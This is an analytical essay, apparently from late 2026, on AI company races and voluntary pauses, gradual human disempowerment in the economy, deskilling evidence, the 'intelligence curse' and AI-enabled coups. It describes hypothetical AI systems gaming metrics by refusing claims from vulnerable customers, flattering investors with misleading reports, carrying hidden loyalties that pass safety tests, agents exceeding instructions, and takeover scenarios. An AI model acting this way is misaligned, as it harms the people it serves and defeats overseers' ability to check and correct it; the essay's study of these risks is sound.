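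The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, has the same limitation. It covers safety controls and audits but doesn't address how fast companies develop AI, and it sets no penalties. In Gan's model, the accord can lower risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. If one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

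*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, "primarily" to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the trained parameters that a thief would copy). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, including people who led capabilities work. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says that self-regulation isn't enough.

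The same day, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that they cross each threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### What the restraint cost

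A pause counts against the race model if the company gave up more than it could spare. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI gave no figure. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more convincing, because it had planned to sell the product within weeks. But OpenAI had recently warned federal agencies about other agents that exceeded their instructions, and releasing one that did the same would have been embarrassing, so self-interest may explain this decision too.

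Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up half of it, which is a serious commercial sacrifice but still leaves the company in front. Lifland estimates that the delay gains the world only two or three days. Both can be right, because a delay can set a company back substantially and still do almost nothing for everyone else.

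Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't verify the new one. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the company went on releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also quotes Amodei's claim that by holding back Mythos from February to June, Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay was longer than the one that made headlines and, if his account is accurate, is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up a competitive advantage.

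The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is almost no evidence of how much the company lost by delaying. Investors could have read about the delay a month earlier, and some funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a set of stock indexes. METR's finding of a doubled pace is better evidence, because three of the unreleased models it is based on finished training around the months of the pauses.

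So the restraint of 2026 was real but did little to set companies back, and I read it as correcting the race model more than refuting it. Warnings made companies more careful than they would have been if they had chosen their level of caution once, at the start of the race, but competition still limited how long they paused. The staff transfers could turn out to be the best evidence against that reading, because people who work on security aren't building the next model, and the amount of lost development work grows for as long as they stay there.

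How much of its lead a company is willing to give up also depends on politics. When calls for a slowdown grew in September, President Trump told reporters that the country was "leading China by a lot" and wouldn't slow down, the Los Angeles Times reports. But in the race model, a long lead makes it safe to slow down.

OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text and the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ. Publishing this could help companies agree on thresholds, but it would also let rivals see how closely they trail OpenAI, and similar knowledge made the teams in Armstrong's race model more reckless. If evaluators reported on a company's precautions but kept its capabilities confidential, rivals would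 have a reason to trust the company without learning how close the race is.

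## How dependence on automated systems weakens human control of the economy

Companies that use AI but don't develop it also compete with each other. An insurer has to keep its costs close to its rivals', even if it doesn't need the most capable model. According to the control claim, people could gradually lose their say over the economy through many ordinary business decisions made under this pressure, without any malfunction or takeover.

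### From a cheaper task to a costly reversal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer pays $40 to have a person settle a claim and $4 to have AI settle it. If the insurer uses AI but has a person check every decision, at $20 a check, each claim costs $24. A rival that checks only one claim in twenty spends $5 a claim and can charge its customers less. The first insurer has a strong incentive to cut checking, which makes up five-sixths of its costs. The rival comes out ahead unless its extra mistakes cost it more than $19 a claim, and mistakes that hurt only customers add nothing to its costs.

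*Gradual Disempowerment* describes this pressure in general terms in its economic chapter and gives other reasons why firms would prefer AI. A company can copy a trained system for the price of computing power, whereas every new employee takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow rules on wages and working conditions when they hire people, and few equivalent rules apply to AI. Some of AI's cost advantage therefore comes from laws that governments could change.

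People then lose the skills to do the work themselves. The insurer's remaining checkers used to settle claims themselves, but their replacements have only watched a machine do it. Young people may also stop learning the work before AI can do it well, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to settle claims by the time she qualifies has little reason to study the subject, and her employer has little reason to pay for the course. If enough people make the same choice, the shortage of trained staff gives companies another reason to automate.

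Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "enfeeblement" for the end point of this dependence, when people have handed over so many important functions that their know-how has eroded and humanity can't govern itself and depends completely on machines. They compare it to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after passive humans on a spaceship. They also expect displaced workers to struggle to re-enter an industry that AI has partly automated.

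Suppose the insurer once had 1,000 people settling claims and now has 100. If each of them could train four newcomers in three years, the company would then have 500 and wouldn't get back to 1,000 until some time in the second round of training. Meanwhile, it would be paying $40 for work that costs its rivals $5. If it waited until all the experts had retired, it would have nobody to teach the first newcomers.

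People who lose a skill can still control the work if they can judge the results, so losing the ability to judge is more serious. Hardly anyone in a rich country can plough a field with horses, but a farmer can see whether a tractor has ploughed the field and can buy a different one if it hasn't. The insurer could likewise replace one AI system with another, without retraining anybody, as long as someone could tell which system was better. In a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he thinks the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

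In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave two reasons why people would eventually be unable to undo such changes: they would have no other way of getting the work done, and the systems they relied on could stop them. The second reason rests on the much stronger assumption that AI systems would resist. The first requires only that switching the machines off would be ruinous for the economy, which is already true of plenty of infrastructure. Few governments, for example, would shut down the electricity grid because they disliked how its operators ran it.

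### Decisions that follow what machines can measure

The insurer also has to tell the AI system what counts as settling a claim well. It can easily measure how quickly the system closes claims, how much it pays out and how many customers complain, but not whether customers got what they were owed. A system that learns to raise its score might refuse claims from people who are unlikely to appeal, such as the very old or ill, because this would close claims quickly, reduce payouts and draw few complaints.

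The first part of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe that ends "with a whimper". Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals where the result is easy to see. An AI system can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the advice was right. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make people wealthier on paper than to give them effective control over resources.

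People already manage by imperfect measures, and the results are usually tolerable because someone eventually notices the problems and intervenes. Christiano worries that machines will improve at raising the measured figures much faster than people improve at noticing what the figures leave out. Companies would start by profiting from things customers want and end up making more of their profits by manipulating customers and regulators, while their accounts showed success at each step.

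People have overruled or corrected some automated systems in the past, which is somewhat reassuring. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer and a method he had invented to work out the best diet for himself. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he went back to choosing his meals by common sense. More recently, YouTube, which used to recommend the videos that drew the most clicks, changed its system to take account of feedback from viewers.

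But Dantzig could see that the diet was absurd, and it had no effect unless he chose to follow it. The insurer's refusals take effect at once, and each looks plausible. YouTube's case is closer to the insurer's, but YouTube had a commercial reason to change, since annoyed viewers leave. Hendrycks and Mazeika still use clicks and viewing time as examples of measures that often conflict with people's wellbeing.

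Carl Shulman made a better objection in the discussion below *What failure looks like*. He argued that if people had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, they would immediately use them to build better ones and to reverse problems such as manipulative social media. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. He therefore thought a long, comfortable decline was unstable and the world would end up at one extreme or the other.

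Christiano had said earlier in the discussion that the period he described might last only about a year before AI systems took over openly, and that he focused on it because it was the last time people could still have acted. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. So the essay describes what he thought failure would probably look like if it happened, which is a weaker claim than its title may suggest.

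Shulman's argument depends on people agreeing that something needs to be reversed. The insurer's shareholders are happy with its results, and so are most of its customers, who pay less and have never made a claim. Better AI could help an investigator find the customers the insurer cheated, but someone would have to pay for the investigation, and the insurer would have AI too.

### Relative and absolute loss of control

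How quickly could this matter for the whole economy? Suppose that AI directs 5% of output today, in the sense that it makes the everyday decisions and nobody reviews most of them. Suppose too that this part grows by 30% a year and the rest by 2%. If total output starts at 100, AI's share after $t$ years is

$$\frac{5 \times 1.3^t}{5 \times 1.3^t + 95 \times 1.02^t}$$

| Year | Output directed by AI | Output directed by people | AI's share |
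|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 5 | 19 | 105 | 15% |
| 10 | 69 | 116 | 37% |
| 15 | 256 | 128 | 67% |
| 20 | 950 | 141 | 87% |

AI directs half of the economy after about twelve years. Yet the part that people direct never shrinks, and after twenty years it is almost 50% larger than at the start, so the people who work in it might reasonably feel that things are going well.

People may keep their purchasing power, or even become much richer through investments or government payments, while influencing a shrinking share of economic activity. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment. Measured growth would be strong, but eventually most activity might consist of building computing infrastructure for purposes unrelated to anyone's needs.

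In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy's measured output is high. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If a household's income rises by half over the twenty years, as human-directed output does in the table, but rent and energy triple in price, the household can afford only half as much of either. Producers might also stop making things for people because selling to AI businesses is more profitable. Entertainment could meanwhile become almost free, which would make living standards harder to judge.

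The absolute form is clearly a disaster, but people may disagree about the relative form. Someone who cares mainly about living standards could accept it if people lived comfortably, even as a small part of an economy dominated by machines. Others, who care about what humanity might do over the next million years, would see an enormous loss if people could never again direct most of the available resources.

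Some researchers expect the relative form to end in disaster too. Andrew Critch, whom *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, wrote in 2024 that he saw an additional 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI and going extinct as a result, for instance through pollution or the exhaustion of resources. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This estimate is his personal judgment, and people might intervene at many points between the automation of industry and human extinction.

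The table's assumption that AI-directed output grows by 30% a year is also very strong. It implies that the whole economy would be growing by about a quarter each year towards the end, which no country has ever sustained, and shortages of power stations and chips could well prevent it. If AI-directed output grew by 10% a year instead, its share would be only 19% after twenty years and would take about 39 years to reach half. The share rises in both cases, but slower growth leaves much more time to write laws and notice mistakes.

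### Whether owners and consumers stay in charge

People can keep control of an economy even when AI directs a large share of its output. When a computer trades stocks for a pension fund, it makes the decisions, but the pensioners get the money and the trustees can switch the computer off. In principle, AI could direct 87% of output on behalf of human owners who spend the proceeds as they like.

People currently steer the economy as workers and as buyers. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that wages have taken around 60% of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Some of this steering is deliberate, as when workers strike, customers boycott, or some graduates refuse to work for a tobacco company, which then has to pay more for talent. Most of it is unintended, because a business that makes nothing people want loses its customers. AI workers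 don't strike or turn down tobacco companies, and people who have lost their wages can't buy much. If AI replaced most labour, people's influence would therefore rest mainly on what they owned and what governments gave them.

People have long owned companies without running them, and millions hold shares in firms whose managers they couldn't name. Stephen Bainbridge, a legal scholar writing for the Cato Institute, argues that ownership and control of American public corporations separated very early, and that this separation may be essential to them because it lets one central body make decisions.

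Shareholders still have some power over those managers through the threat of a takeover, as the economist David Friedman (2009) explains. If managers run a company badly, its share price falls, and someone who thinks they could do better can buy enough shares to vote out the board, then sell at a profit when the company improves. This threat gives managers a reason not to stray too far from what shareholders want. The same mechanism could work on a company run by AI, and a buyer might find it easier to replace software than a well-connected chief executive.

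But shareholder pressure keeps companies focused on profit, and that focus leads the insurer to stop checking its claims. If its board cautiously kept paying $24 to check each claim, the insurer would be a good takeover target. So shareholders can control the company's goals and still have no practical way to keep people involved in its decisions.

To stay in control, owners also need to know what is going on. In Christiano's scenario, investors get richer and try to use their money to change the world, but their advisers learn to make them feel that they have succeeded. The investors keep their legal rights and still give instructions, but they cannot independently check the glowing reports they receive.

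Property does not keep its importance in a fast-growing economy either. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. This happened without anyone confiscating their estates. In the table's economy, someone who began with 1% of all wealth and invested it entirely in the slow-growing part would have just under 0.14% after twenty years, despite being almost 50% richer. Someone who owned 1% of everything, including the AI businesses, would keep their share. That is a good argument for spreading ownership widely, but doing so helps only those who have something to invest and can buy into the new companies before they grow.

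How much owners spend also affects how fast their wealth grows. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. One spends half its return and the other reinvests everything. After thirty years, the second group is about four times as rich. If AI businesses reinvest nearly all their profits while people live on theirs, the businesses that serve human wants least directly will grow fastest, even if everyone obeys the law.

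Defenders of the market have a strong reply. Companies buy a great deal from each other today, but a steel mill ultimately earns its money because people want cars, and investors pay for data centres because they expect customers. If companies produced only for each other, their owners would have nothing to enjoy, so we should expect them to demand dividends eventually.

That reply works as long as people receive the profits and decide what to do with them. It fails if AI systems come to control assets independently of any human owner, a possibility that *Gradual Disempowerment* also raises. Courts don't currently let software own property outright, but an AI system in charge of spending at a company with an inattentive board could come fairly close to that kind of control.

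Even if humans keep control of the economy, that control could be concentrated in a small group. If wages disappeared and a few thousand families owned the AI industry, nearly everyone else would lose their influence over the economy. Widespread ownership or generous public payments could prevent that, but the payments would depend on the government continuing to make them.

### What happens to skills

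Direct evidence about enfeeblement comes from narrow professions. The best-known recent case is colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI to point out adenomas. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out there without AI in the three months before and the three months after.

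Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. When they later worked without it again, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is surprisingly large for people who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the workload or the kinds of patients. One sign of such a change is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, which is also lower than the doctors' unaided rate before AI arrived. If AI helps at all, as randomised trials have generally found, then either the doctors got considerably worse or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover with practice. It concerns only individual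 skill, since the doctors remained in charge of every examination.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and steer by hand, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse.

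If claims handling is anything like flying, the insurer's checkers would still be able to do the routine parts of the job but would lose the judgment they need when the machine is wrong. However, the experiment tested only sixteen pilots in a simulator, and it didn't follow them over time or compare them with pilots who had never used automation, so it can't show how much skill automation took away.

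Aviation is also the best example of an industry that has kept its dependence on automation under control. Pilots have to pass regular simulator checks, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to give them more practice at flying by hand. Flying became much safer over the same decades that it became more automated. But airlines face two pressures that the insurer does not. Regulators impose the checks on every airline, so none can undercut the others by skipping them, and accidents are too public to ignore.

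### Adoption and jobs so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, but the share that answer yes is a poor guide to who controls the economy. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts as much as an insurer that has automated its claims department. The share also doesn't measure how much output AI directs, or whether anyone checks the results.

The evidence on jobs is more worrying for young people than for workers as a whole. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of records from the large American payroll company ADP, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. If companies stop hiring beginners, they'll have fewer experts in ten years, which is how anticipatory disinvestment would start.

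AI may not have caused the 13% relative decline in young people's employment in some jobs. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates hit some of the same occupations. The researchers try to account for what happened at each firm, but they can't assign AI to companies at random. The decline also doesn't mean that young people's overall employment fell by 13%, since those who can't get one kind of job may take another. And the figures measure employment rather than human control, since a company could employ fewer junior staff while its senior staff still made every important decision.

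Rising wages would not rule out a later collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* presents a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, because people are still essential for the rest, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. The model assumes that AI eventually takes over every task. If some valuable tasks always need people, wages could keep rising.

Other statistics would measure human control of the economy more directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of output, counted separately from the shares that go to labour and capital. Companies could already report some of this, but few have a reason to. Without these figures, nobody can say whether the 5% at the start of the table is too high or too low for 2026.

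### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the most developed reply in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to be as transformative as electricity or the internet. They think people will adapt to it over decades and remain in control.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process in which organisations learn to use those products. Laboratories can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator before it can use the model. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and work around them, which took decades. Self-driving cars also took many years to go from impressive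 demonstrations to a public service. In the slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and says testing a model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

AI use can also be shallower than headlines suggest. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The models are far better now, so the same survey would probably give a higher figure today, but people can still try a tool without relying on it.

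Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems without giving them perfect values. People can limit what a system can do where they use it, audit its decisions, monitor it for odd behaviour, install fail-safes that cut it off, and give it only the access its task requires. The insurer could let AI approve any claim under $1,000 and send every refusal to a person. As machines take over the work, a growing share of human jobs would consist of specifying, supervising and checking it, much as factory workers moved from doing heavy work to operating the machines that did it.

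Companies have a selfish reason to keep their AI under control, because AI that they can't control is usually bad for business. An airline whose booking system gave away free flights would fix it that afternoon, so there is good reason to expect firms to catch the failures that cost them money. But an insurer whose AI wrongly refuses claims from people who won't appeal profits from the failure, and its own auditors may have no instructions to look for it.

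Competition threatens these same AI control jobs in the insurer's case, where a full check costs five times as much as the work. Narayanan and Kapoor can be right about these jobs only if checking becomes cheaper as AI improves, or if customers and regulators insist on it. Both happen in some industries. An accountant can learn a lot about a set of transactions by testing a sample, and other AI systems can help her choose the sample. But a supervisor who relies on a second AI system to check the first needs some way of judging the second.

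*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, a wish the critique's author admits to sharing, but this doesn't make the essay wrong. A more substantial difficulty is that AI, unlike the electric motor, might help reorganize the workplaces that adopt it. If AI systems can write the new procedures, convert the old records and train the staff, they will remove some of the delays that held back earlier technologies. Other delays will remain, because getting a regulator's approval and earning customers' trust still take time.

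Slow adoption doesn't by itself preserve human control, as the 39-year version of the table shows, but it gives people time to decide which decisions they want to keep. A law could require every insurer to have a person check one claim in five. That would raise the cost of a claim from $5 to $8, but no insurer would lose customers to another by obeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the more value such rules sacrifice, the harder companies will try to get round them. Saving $3 a claim is a modest temptation, but companies would have far more to gain from evading a rule that kept people in charge of most of the economy. Such a rule would hold only if governments were still willing and able to enforce it against the companies bearing its cost.

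## How a more powerful AI sector weakens human control of politics

Citizens can vote for a government that will enforce such a rule. They also have leverage over it between elections, because a government needs people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that this dependence may keep governments responsive more than elections do, and AI could remove it without anyone changing a constitution. A small group might also use AI to seize power, and AI companies could gain influence over the officials who regulate them.

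### Why governments need their citizens

Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year from people's wages and spending, and $20 billion from companies. A school programme that costs $5 billion a year eventually raises people's incomes, and the taxes they pay, by 10%. That brings in an extra $8 billion a year, so even a ruler who cared only about revenue would pay for it. Now suppose AI does most of the work and people pay only $10 billion in tax, while AI companies pay far more. The programme would still cost $5 billion but bring in only $1 billion, so the same ruler would rather build power stations for data centres.

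Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, on this change in incentives. States have a financial reason to provide schools, roads and fair courts, because these make people more productive. Drago and Laine argue that losing this incentive threatens even jobs often considered safe from AI because people will always want a human to do them, such as teaching. They say parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but the government will have lost its financial reason to fund the schools.

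The ruler in the example faces no elections. In a democracy, a party that closed the schools would probably lose the next election, regardless of how the schools affected government revenue. So the argument is mainly about whether democracy would last. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to educate people and extend their political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped both become democracies about two generations later.

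Soldiers and police limit what a government can do. They may overthrow a government that mistreats the people they come from, or stand aside while others do. Individuals can also refuse orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might do neither. AI surveillance could also help a government detect protest movements before they grew, making it harder for citizens to threaten unrest even if they kept the right to vote.

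Drago and Laine give an ancient example of how weapons can change who holds power. Bronze weapons were highly effective, but bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers had them, who dominated the battlefield. Iron later let states arm much of the population. Power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse that change if a few people could control an army without soldiers.

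A state also depends on the people who interpret its rules. A tax inspector can accept a reasonable excuse, and a judge can notice that a law makes no sense in a particular case. If AI drafts the laws, advises ministers and decides routine cases, elections may continue while voters, and even politicians, understand less and less of what the government does. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that such a state might look excellent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Governments would therefore have good reasons to build one, even if they didn't fear falling behind countries that already had.

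### Evidence from oil states

Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their revenue without taxing their citizens' work. According to Drago and Laine, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on companies of every kind made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI pushed that share towards the oil states' levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

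Oil money can have very different results. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there remained extremely poor.

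Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people under an autocrat with advanced AI, since surveillance and drones could make a revolt hopeless. They find Norway more encouraging. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, but the country already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil.

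Researchers disagree about how far oil causes autocracy. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. He adds that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. The most reliable finding is that oil helps existing autocracies survive, while the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism, and they haven't found the same effects for most other minerals, which casts doubt on any theory based on revenue alone.

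Other researchers deny that the resource curse exists. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and so end up both autocratic and dependent on oil, even if oil didn't cause the autocracy. To account for this, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods instead of only comparing them with one another. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and in many of their calculations resources seemed to help democracy.

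Ross co-wrote a reply, *The Big Oil Change*, using the same historical data. It concedes that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s but finds a pronounced curse from about 1980. It suggests this is because foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until governments in developing countries captured it.

If that explanation is right, the effect of AI on politics depends on who gets the money. A government that taxed AI heavily could become independent of its citizens, as the oil states did. If it failed to tax AI, it would still need its citizens' money, but it would face companies much richer than itself. Many countries would have no large AI company to tax.

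AI revenue might also have a stronger effect than oil revenue. Oil runs out, which gives a country like Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and employ its people in them. Even the richest oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so the oil evidence can't test the most worrying part of the argument, which is that machines could replace them. The evidence gives fair support to the claim that AI revenue would help autocracies last, but little support to the claim that it would destroy established democracies.

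### Seizing power with fewer people

Democracy could also end suddenly. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. People planning a coup normally need many others to carry out their orders, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody.

Suppose a plot needs 50 people and each has a 95% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If AI does most of their work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to about 77%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how needing fewer people can make a plot much more likely to get all the cooperation it needs, even if each person is no more willing to help.

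Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone senior at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its models, which would pass safety tests and then act on that loyalty once the army was using them. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy and break into computers until nobody could resist them.

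Copies of one AI system are unlikely to decide independently of each other. A coup plot that depends on a model may fail completely if that model reliably refuses to help, but a hidden loyalty in the model could affect every copy at once. Copies don't always behave alike, though. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents stayed out of July's attack on Hugging Face.

The paper recommends training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems so that no group has a monopoly. It also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing access seems to conflict with the advice to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, but the conflict is manageable if the institutions are courts, legislatures and vetted safety organisations. Each additional institution still gives thieves another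 place to steal the model.

The argument doesn't apply to the systems of 2026, which can't replace an army or run a ministry. It also assumes that AI will be able to do this work before societies have adopted safeguards. But if citizens waited to demand safeguards until their country's forces were largely automated, the people in charge might have no reason to agree.

### How the industry gains influence

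AI companies can use political spending to get what they want from a government without overthrowing it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, with more than $100 million for the 2026 American elections. The group favors a single set of light national AI rules over varying state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups to spend on state elections.

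Anthropic spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI regulation. The industry therefore doesn't have a single political programme, and companies that fund opposing candidates partly cancel out each other's influence. But money from both sides helps AI companies decide which AI issues candidates have to address. Spending can also overstate influence, since donors often back candidates who would have won anyway, or understate it, since a legislator may drop a bill just because she fears becoming the next target.

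#### Knowledge that only the companies have

Officials who want to regulate AI need to know what it can do, and AI companies have most of the evidence. Mother Jones reports that the companies decide what access outside evaluators such as METR get, although state laws and the White House agreement are slowly introducing requirements for independent audits. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. When METR studied Anthropic's research, the company decided what readers could see of the study.

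None of METR's staff held Anthropic shares at the time of the study, but one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that anyone who receives a similar offer must step aside. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. None of this suggests that METR distorted its findings. But unlike a bank inspector, an evaluator that a company can shut out has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

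This dependence affects public decisions. In November OpenAI published research on its own models, using richer data than METR's report on Anthropic did. OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of progress, on a measure similar to the one behind the doubling METR reported. The two companies may really differ, or one of the measurements may be misleading. To find out whether AI development was running out of control, a legislator would need to see both companies' records, and she has no right to see either.

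Governments also come to rely on AI companies' products. If a tax office processed its returns with one company's model, a regulator who suspended that model would disrupt the government's income. Keeping a second supplier ready would reduce this problem, but the government would have to pay for both.

No court can enforce September's White House accord, but President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026). The president had his own reasons for agreeing to it, apart from any industry lobbying. He had promised never to "stifle" AI and believed that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The accord is therefore better evidence that the government relied on the companies' cooperation than that the companies forced it to do so.

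#### Persuasion

AI can also change what voters want. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. The donation result is more impressive because people can say they agree with an argument without meaning it, but a donation costs them money.

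The effect on an election could still be modest. People have to be willing to talk to the AI, and party loyalty may be harder to change than a decision about a small donation. Opposing campaigns can also use the same tools. But AI makes persuasion cheaper as well as more effective. If a conversation with a canvasser costs $10 and one with an AI costs 10 cents, the budget for 10,000 conversations with canvassers would cover a million with AI. This helps a campaign with money but few volunteers more than one that already has thousands of volunteers. The companies that own the best models could also use them for their own campaigns or refuse them to opponents.

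#### Laws that passed anyway

The industry has not been able to prevent binding laws. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 2024. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

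| Law | Where companies stood |
|---|---|
| California's 2024 bill, SB 1047 (vetoed) | OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version |
| California's 2025 law, SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it before it passed |
| New York's RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final version |
| EU AI Act's code of practice for general models (voluntary, to help companies comply) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused |

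California and New York passed milder laws than legislators first proposed. The New York legislature's version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the technology industry lobbied, the final law set the limits at $1 million and $3 million. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026), although the same amendments ban some kinds of AI-generated sexual imagery.

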